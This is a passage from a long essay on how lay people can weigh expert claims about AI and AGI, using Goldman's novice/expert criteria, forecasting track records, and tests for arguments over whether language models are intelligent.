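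The label matters much less without a stake of this kind. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition that requires employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and finds that AI clearly hasn't met it. An employer deciding whom to hire learns something from that finding, but not from his remark that readers can call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want to.

The test is weakest when a definition has its effect slowly, by changing what people aim for. A laboratory that defines AGI by economically valuable work will probably build different systems from one that defines it by the ability to learn new skills, even if no single decision depends on the wording. This effect on goals is the main reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues care about the term. Someone who applies the test carelessly could dismiss their concern as a quarrel about words, because the decisions it affects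 are years away and will be made by other people.

### How to measure the debate

The claim that too much of the AGI debate is about easy questions rests on impressions. Critics of the term such as Mitchell, Toner, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite no measurement of how much of the debate goes to each kind of question. People probably notice arguments over whether a model is AGI more than they notice engineers discussing error rates.

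Researchers could measure without much difficulty whether people discussing AI spend more time on the questions they understand best or on those where a wrong answer could do the most harm. They could draw 200 hours at random from recordings of podcasts, conference panels and legislative hearings about AI. They shouldn't search for "AGI" to find the recordings, because that would favor discussions of it. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study would independently assign each minute to a question from a fixed list, such as whether a system is AGI, how often it fails or how it works. Other people, chosen to resemble the speakers, would rate how well they themselves understood each question and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The researchers would then check which ratings more closely matched the time spent on each question.

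The same two people could also record whether each speaker who discusses AGI names a decision or prediction that depends on the answer. If most do, the debate is less trivial than its critics think, even if it goes on for a long time.

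## How to tell whether a speaker is informed

The tenant doesn't know enough about language models to check what her brother says about them, which is why she asks him. She can only decide how far to trust him, and that seems to take some of the knowledge she lacks. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

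Suppose a colleague of the tenant's brother, who also trains language models, tells her that the chatbot does understand her lease. She now has two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a lay person's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought a lay person could do somewhat better, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the two experts' credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

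### What she can learn from the argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for someone who lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one outside the specialist field, which a lay person may be able to check. Most of what the two researchers say about the inside of a network is esoteric for the tenant. She can't tell whether their premises are true or how well they support the conclusions, so the arguments give her little direct reason to believe either researcher.

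The tenant can still watch how the argument goes. If the colleague answers each of the brother's objections but the brother can't answer the colleague's, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the colleague knows more, even if she can't judge the answers themselves. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, because people can be coached to do this without knowing the subject. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses. A good manner also helps speakers on podcasts and conference stages, where much of the public hears about AI.

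Counting unanswered objections is a poor way to tell who is informed when the dispute is about the word "intelligent", because both speakers can always find a reply. One can answer any success by saying that it isn't real understanding, and the other can answer any failure by saying that people make mistakes too.

### How much agreement adds

The tenant might next ask how many other experts take each side. Goldman warns that extra voices may add nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. In general, if X already believes a claim, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

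P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

Y can fail this condition even if he copies only some of X's opinions. If he adopts 40% of them and is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones, he still adds nothing.

For example, suppose a tenant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's chatbots will read leases as reliably as a solicitor. Suppose also that each expert who works it out alone would say yes 70% of the time if this is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

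| What she hears | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One expert says yes | 70% |
| Three say yes, each having worked it out alone | 93% |
| Three say yes, two of them repeating the first | 70% |
| Eleven say yes, ten of them repeating the first, and two others say no, each having worked it out alone | 30% |

In the last case she should side with the two against the eleven.

Real experts on AI are somewhere between these extremes, since they read many of the same papers and try the same models. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows how opinions can share a source. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. Those who gave high estimates often cited the same January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of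 Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. To the extent that they simply relied on this statement, their estimates added little to Hassabis's own opinion.

Goldman allows that someone who hears an opinion from another person can still add support for it by looking for objections and finding that they fail. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his own estimate. But he also asked whether it was hype, read the prize's rules and considered how long the problems had stood. His forecast therefore counts for more than a repetition, though less than a fully independent forecast. A lay person can often tell these kinds of agreement apart by asking an expert where the opinion came from.

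Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic. Credentials are only as reliable as the field that awards them. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who questioned whether many highly credentialed mental health professionals had real expertise.

The brother's doctorate is good evidence that he can train a network, because his examiners knew how to train one and could tell whether he did too. They had no agreed answer to whether a language model understands anything, so they couldn't have tested him on it. His colleague presumably has a similar doctorate, so their degrees don't help the tenant decide which of them to believe.

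### Experts outside their own field

Some people know a field well without working in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough skill to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of its language to discuss it competently with people who have that skill. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long time, and reading the papers isn't enough. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist each answered questions about the subject, and nine physicists tried to tell which answers were his. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

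A journalist or philosopher who has spent years among AI engineers may be able to explain their disagreements accurately, and may notice when a company claims more in an announcement than its engineers would. That doesn't make her a good judge of whether an untried training method will work. Lay people can hardly distinguish her from someone who has only picked up the vocabulary, especially in writing, since anyone can now get it from a chatbot. Engineers can tell the difference, so one sign that she is informed is that they bother to argue with her.

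By contrast, some speakers are real experts, but in a different field from the one they are discussing. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, and says we should doubt their reliability there. His first example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this claim and rejected it.

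But some questions span several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized, and *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires engineering, climatology and more. Whether a chatbot is intelligent is also a hybridized question, so the brother, a psychologist and a solicitor would each trespass by answering all of it alone. They could answer it better together, and Ballantyne accepts such collaboration as a remedy for trespassing.

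Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never settles who sets the boundaries between fields and neglects the good trespassers might do. The objection has some force here, because if only AI researchers could speak about machine intelligence, nobody would remind them of what psychologists learned from testing people.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, experts who pass judgment on questions outside their own field, can justify doing so more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they bring relevant skills and evidence. They must also know when and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the structure of their debates very seriously.

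A speaker can also tell listeners where his expertise ends. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever listeners might think they are speaking within it. The brother would follow this guideline if he told his sister that he knows how the chatbot learned to write but not whether the letter is legally sound. If he says this unprompted, she has some reason to trust the rest of what he says more.

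### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Experts often can't give reasons that a lay person could follow, and sometimes they only have a feeling. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about such feelings. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who made poor predictions. In a 2009 paper that explained both findings, they concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

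Questions about AI meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Question | When the expert finds out | Is there a regular pattern to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the training reduce errors? | Within hours or days | Mostly |
| Which leases will this chatbot get wrong? | Within minutes, if a lawyer checks | Yes, until the company changes the model |
| What will the best models do in a year? | In a year | Partly, since trends can break |
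| When will AGI arrive? | Perhaps in decades, and only once | There is no earlier case |
| Is the chatbot intelligent? | Never, unless people agree on a test | Not without an agreed test |

The brother's instincts about training are probably good because he has had thousands of chances to find out he was wrong, though even good instincts become less reliable as new models replace old ones. He has had almost no such chances with leases, unless he has read many of the chatbot's letters alongside a lawyer's corrections, and his sister may well have seen more of its legal work than he has. Experience can't have trained his or his colleague's intuitions about when AGI will arrive.

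### Track records

Goldman thought past success might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't mark an expert's answers without knowing the right ones, but many esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, later become exoteric, so that anyone can check them. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it is. A listener who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. The record counts for more when there were many possible answers. Correctly predicting which one of twelve leases a chatbot will get wrong is more impressive than predicting that it will make a mistake.

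The best-known attempt to apply this to AI was flawed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts, with dates 15 to 25 years ahead the most common in both groups. But the comparison was based on a misread spreadsheet column, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

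Armstrong then compared the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but these percentages are based on small numbers. AGI researchers resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table can't show which group was right. It also covers only people who chose to make a prediction, who may be unusual. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

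The dates in later surveys varied widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the corresponding date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

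Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest figures, from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

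#### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute has scored some shorter-range ones. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate, and it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked around the third percentile of participants. This counts against *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, in which Mizrahi argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. But the typical individual forecaster, expert or not, failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, so he has a point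 about how accurate experts are.

Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

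The experts may have been more accurate about AI because experts tend to be optimistic about their own field's technology and that optimism happened to be right, rather than because they knew more about AI. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

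The Millennium Prize forecasts also look too cautious. In late summer 2025, the LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping with one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar odds. About a year later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of Riemann. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. Mathematicians knew better than anyone how hard the problem was, but the date also depended on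 how fast AI would improve.

The 2027 figure isn't clearly wrong, though, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so a forecaster who foresaw the mathematics but hadn't read the rules would lose points for 2027. Reading the exact question helps before relying on anyone's score.

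Forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked how long the horizon would be by the end of the year if models had to succeed 80% of the time. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

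A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the scored questions was unrelated to how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100. The tenant can use the brother's record on leases to judge his next prediction about leases, but it is little help in judging his views on AGI.

She can also now get a forecast from an AI. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that it is unclear how far this extends to other kinds. The question of when AGI will arrive is very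 different from those on which AI forecasters earned their record.

### Who gains from the claim

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a lay person to find out. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' studies were not necessarily wrong, since a company may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look good. Either way, someone who reads only those studies will get too favourable a picture of the drugs.

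People who work at AI companies may own shares that rise when the public expects great things from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed, and three of them came from heads of AI companies. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman predicted agents joining the workforce, and Dario Amodei predicted AI writing 90% of code, all by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their high profile are a poor sample, and a prediction that is wrong by a year can still be closer to the truth than a prediction of no progress.

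Doubters can also have a stake in their view. A professor who has taught for ten years that neural networks can't reason would have to take back books and lectures to change position, and may have grants for a rival approach. Good Judgment, a company whose business is human superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that people were overstating how soon superforecasters expected AI to beat them. The company would benefit if customers believed this, but it may also be right about what the survey found, and anyone can check by comparing the survey report with the summary.

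A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but that interest matters less once somebody has checked. Alpöge works for Anthropic and announced his proof in the same week that the company's shares began trading, as International Business Times reports. Sceptics had good reason to be suspicious until independent specialists certified the proof the next day.

When a claim can't be checked yet, it can also be a mistake to ignore a speaker who has an interest in it. Hassabis had an obvious interest when he suggested in January 2025 that a Millennium problem might be solved within a year and a half. The president of the Clay Institute, who had no AI to sell, said that June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about those problems. A rival of DeepMind solved one 15 months later. Hassabis was wrong about who would solve it and slightly wrong about when, but anyone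 who had dismissed his forecast entirely would have been more wrong.

Goldman worried most about a bias that a whole field shares, because the novice then has no unbiased insider to consult. For example, researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. AI builders gain from impressing people and safety organisations may gain from alarming them, so both have a reason to describe the systems as powerful. Some researchers may also see what they hope for. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, those who aimed to build intelligent technology were more likely to think it already existed. Critics outside the field are useful partly because they don't share these incentives, though they have their own.

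### When a lay person can hold out

All this evidence may still leave the tenant undecided. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether a novice who is in doubt can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing rival experts. This view seems too pessimistic where experts have records that anyone can read, but about right for the two researchers at dinner, who have similar training and no record on the question.

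She can reasonably doubt an expert who speaks outside his field. If her brother says the letter is useless, she can ask how he knows, since he is not a lawyer. She can also doubt an expert when she has seen the result herself. If he says that no language model can find a deadline in a forty-page lease and she has just watched one do it, she does not need to understand neural networks to know he is wrong about that.

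An outsider can sometimes find a specific mistake in experts' work. After the first LEAP results came out, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented one figure as the chance experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had been estimating what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist who was sure that a fifth of her colleagues would choose it should answer 20%, even if she thought rapid progress almost impossible. The institute revised its report, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The objection required no expertise in AI, and it identified exactly what the experts needed to check.

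A lay person's mere feeling that the experts must be wrong, however, is weak evidence against specialists who reached the same view separately, on a question where they get prompt feedback. Feeling strongly doesn't help, because people often overrate their own understanding. If the brother and his colleague agree that a chatbot writes its replies instead of looking them up in a database, the tenant should believe them.

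Qualified people disagree about whether the chatbot is intelligent, nobody has a track record of getting this right, and there is no feedback to learn from. The tenant can reasonably keep her own view, as long as she holds it tentatively, or have no view at all. If she doesn't accept her brother's verdict, she doesn't have to accept his colleague's, and she can decide whether to have a solicitor read the letter without settling which of them is right.

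## How to test a claim about machine intelligence

The tenant's brother and his colleague have similar training and no track record on whether chatbots are intelligent, so learning more about the two men won't settle the question for her. She can instead examine their claims using five tests, which work equally well on claims from a professor or a neighbour. An exchange that began in the journal *Nature* in February 2026 is a good place to try the tests, because everyone involved wrote down their reasons.

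### The argument in Nature and the replies

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four of them work in philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Something has general intelligence if it has enough breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within them). There is no exact threshold, but people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.
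2. It need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does or surpass people.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
5. Current LLMs converse adequately, reach gold-medal standard in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. We credit individual people on much weaker evidence.
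6. So we should conclude that LLMs have general intelligence too.

Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, adds that the four also considered a "superhuman" level of evidence, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries. They didn't require it, because few people would meet that standard.

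Chen and colleagues also answered ten objections, often by describing someone who lacks the same feature but is plainly intelligent. To the objection that LLMs have no body, they replied that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that LLMs wait for a prompt, they replied that the Oracle of Delphi also waited to be asked. Others object that LLMs need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

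Some of these answers are too quick. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner pointed out that people who say intelligence requires a body often mean that it requires feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, both of which Hawking had.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the definition and the inference. He says a definition in terms of cognitive tasks may be circular, because "cognitive" often just means "requiring intelligence". He also argues that the definition is so broad that a mere imitation of intelligence would meet it, just as fool's gold would meet a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. Feser takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

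He also denies that sceptics are offering a rival explanation of the evidence. We know stage magicians aren't doing real magic, however good their tricks become, because they use sleight of hand. In the same way, he argues, we know computers only simulate intelligence because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing LLMs with people. He argues that when we call a person intelligent, we have no other explanation for what they do, but we already have one for an LLM, which is that engineers trained it statistically to predict text. Anyone who wants to show that a machine is intelligent must therefore point to behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

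In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mainly dispute the evidence. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Companies can train models for those tests, and similar answers can come from different processes. In one study they cite, LLMs and people often agreed about how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings.

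### Ban the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He takes an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has if "go round" means being to the north, east, south and west of it, but he hasn't if it means getting behind it. Once people see that the phrase can mean either, the dispute is resolved.

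To find out whether people disagree only about what a word means, Chalmers suggests banning the word. The parties then look for a sentence that leaves it out but still expresses part of their original disagreement. If they find one, they can argue about that. If they can't, they were probably disagreeing only about the word. For "intelligence", the ban should also cover close relatives such as "AGI", "cognitive" and "think".

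When the parties define a word differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own numbered term. Here, intelligence-1 is the breadth and depth that Chen and colleagues describe, and intelligence-2 is the same thing plus goals of one's own. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that LLMs lack persistent goals. Chen and colleagues accept that today's LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted. Both groups therefore agree that LLMs lack intelligence-2, and this part of their dispute is about which of the two should be called "intelligence". It would become factual if, as Conner suggests, a system without goals of its own also can't adapt to new situations. We can ask whether that is true without using the word "intelligence".

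Quattrociocchi and colleagues think history justifies using the stricter meaning. But early definitions of AGI differed (Voss's, for example, required a system to improve itself), and the oldest meaning of a word isn't necessarily the most useful.

Their complaint about reliability can be made without the banned words. They say that models which do well under test conditions get worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. For example, people can disagree about whether a model that answers medical exam questions well will do nearly as well on a clinic's untidy records, and they can find out.

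The ban gives a less clear result with Feser. If we bar "intelligence", he can say that LLMs have no concepts, and if we bar "concept", he can say that they have no grasp of meaning. After that he may have no other way to state his claim. Chalmers accepts that a disagreement can be real even when this happens. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their real moral disagreements. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially basic concepts. Meaning may be one of these concepts, so we can't conclude that Feser is arguing only about a word.

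*The Futility of Intelligence*, published on an internet forum, recommends a related practice of deleting "intelligence" from an explanation, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether anything is lost. If somebody says that an AI will use its superior intelligence to take over the world, nothing is lost, because the word didn't explain how the AI would do it. A reader replied that a cheetah can win a race "because it is fast", which rules out a head start or lazy rivals. A general can likewise win because he is intelligent rather than because he had more soldiers.

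The word "intelligence" can explain something if it excludes a rival explanation. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence best explains what LLMs do. The obvious rival explanation is that LLMs recall their training text, so the conclusion is informative only to the extent that Chen and colleagues have ruled out recall.

### Ask what would change the speaker's mind

Quattrociocchi and colleagues do fairly well on this test. They list testable abilities that they think LLMs lack, including long-horizon reasoning and working without people to set up and check each task. But they give no thresholds, and they discount the proofs that models found for some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models mostly recombined existing techniques. Human mathematicians do that too. A critic can discount any proof this way unless he says beforehand what it would have to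 contain.

Chen and colleagues treat errors, slow learning and lack of initiative as inessential, so it is harder to tell what would change their minds. But their definition implies that LLMs would lack depth if they did badly in most subjects on problems unlike anything in their training text. They could specify how badly a model would have to do to lack depth.

No machine could meet Vannacci's condition if we take it literally, because a program's code and numbers account for everything it does. This would be true even of a program with Einstein's abilities. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci explains that a system can be very complex without being mysterious, provided we know its architecture and what its designers trained it to do.

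Perhaps he means only that prediction is enough to explain an LLM's answers. In that case, research on what networks learn does bear on his claim. Li and colleagues' Othello network had learned to track the board, which nobody could have inferred from its training goal. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, holds nearly the opposite view from Vannacci's. He told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

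A reader of Feser's essay asked him whether there is any behaviour that computers will never show because it requires intelligence. The essay names none. Feser says that people can often trip up AI programs, which he treats as a sign that the programs don't understand. But he adds that fixing the errors would only make the simulation more convincing, so he treats failures as evidence for his view while no success could be evidence against it.

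This would be a serious fault in a prediction, but Feser says he is making a conceptual point, which doesn't have to predict anything. One should then ask which argument would change his mind. A critic would probably begin with his premise that nothing in a computer's basic structure is sensitive to meaning.

### Hold people to the same standard

A machine that fails a standard may still have the intelligence most people have, if most people would fail it too. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires outperforming most professionals in every desk job, which no person could do. The definition is still a sensible milestone for an economic forecast.

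Chen and colleagues start from a looser definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The phrase "a human" is ambiguous. If it means humans collectively, the definition excludes every individual, because no one person can draft a tax treaty, interpret between Finnish and Korean, prove theorems in number theory, and do almost everything else that some human can do. Chen and colleagues evidently mean what a single person can do, so anyone who objects that an LLM is bad at one particular thing should check whether the people they call intelligent are good at it.

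The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this habit threatens many comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a network before crediting it with knowing the rules, while ignoring the mistakes people make.

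The test also applies to claims made by enthusiasts. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that LLMs have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The reader wrote that ignoring this is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

We can use one standard for everybody and still draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that we should also use what we know about where the behaviour came from. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocer's shop is fruit, but not if we know that people have been making convincing imitations.

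Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a student and a chatbot each write an excellent answer to an exam question. Before reading the answers, we gave each a 50% chance of being able to solve problems of that kind in general. A student or chatbot with that ability writes an excellent answer 90% of the time. Without it, a student does so 5% of the time and a chatbot 60% of the time, because the chatbot's training text contained thousands of similar answers.

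| | Chance of a good answer with the ability | Chance without it | Chance of having the ability, given a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Chatbot | 90% | 60% | 60% |

We treated the student and the chatbot alike but learned much less about the chatbot. On a question unlike anything in its training text, the chatbot's 60% chance of succeeding without the ability would fall towards the student's 5%, and we would learn nearly as much about it as about the student. Maudlin would reject this last step. He thinks output alone can never establish intelligence, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output.

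### Check what the evidence measures

A test can be accurate and still measure something other than what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined this problem of construct validity in 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

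Exams written for people can be misleading when used to test models. When an exam bans calculators, the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't show how well it handles awkward ones. Old exam questions may also have been in the model's training text. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions on a test were in that text, and the model gets all 60 right, along with 30 of the 40 new ones. It scores 90% overall, but its 75% on the new questions is a better guide to how it will do on next year's test.

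The olympiad results that Chen and colleagues cite largely avoid this problem because the organisers set new questions every year, but the olympiads test a narrow range of skills. Turing test results are weaker evidence. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment had to decide who was human, usually after small talk, so passing showed that a model could seem human.

De Varda and colleagues found that the amount of "reasoning" text that models wrote on a problem predicted how long people spent on it, and concluded that the models' behaviour aligned strongly with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that a correlation isn't enough to show this. Long multiplication takes both a schoolchild and a mechanical calculator longer when the numbers have more digits, although they work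 in quite different ways.

#### Failing to show an ability

A failure can also mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides this when they drop their toys. When researchers show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if it surprised them.

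Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had people raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and teach him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

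Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a vision program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the programs look through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** One program labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the program's own labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
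- **Give each a version of the task that suits it.** People recognise an object in a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then suddenly fail. Machines seemed to get worse only gradually, until researchers tested them on patches chosen for machines.

Some differences remained after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. These networks were much older and simpler than today's LLMs.

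The same distinction matters for language models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model can keep track of a person's false belief. On such a test, a model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers studying LLMs almost always use the distinction to doubt a model's successes and hardly ever to discount its failures.

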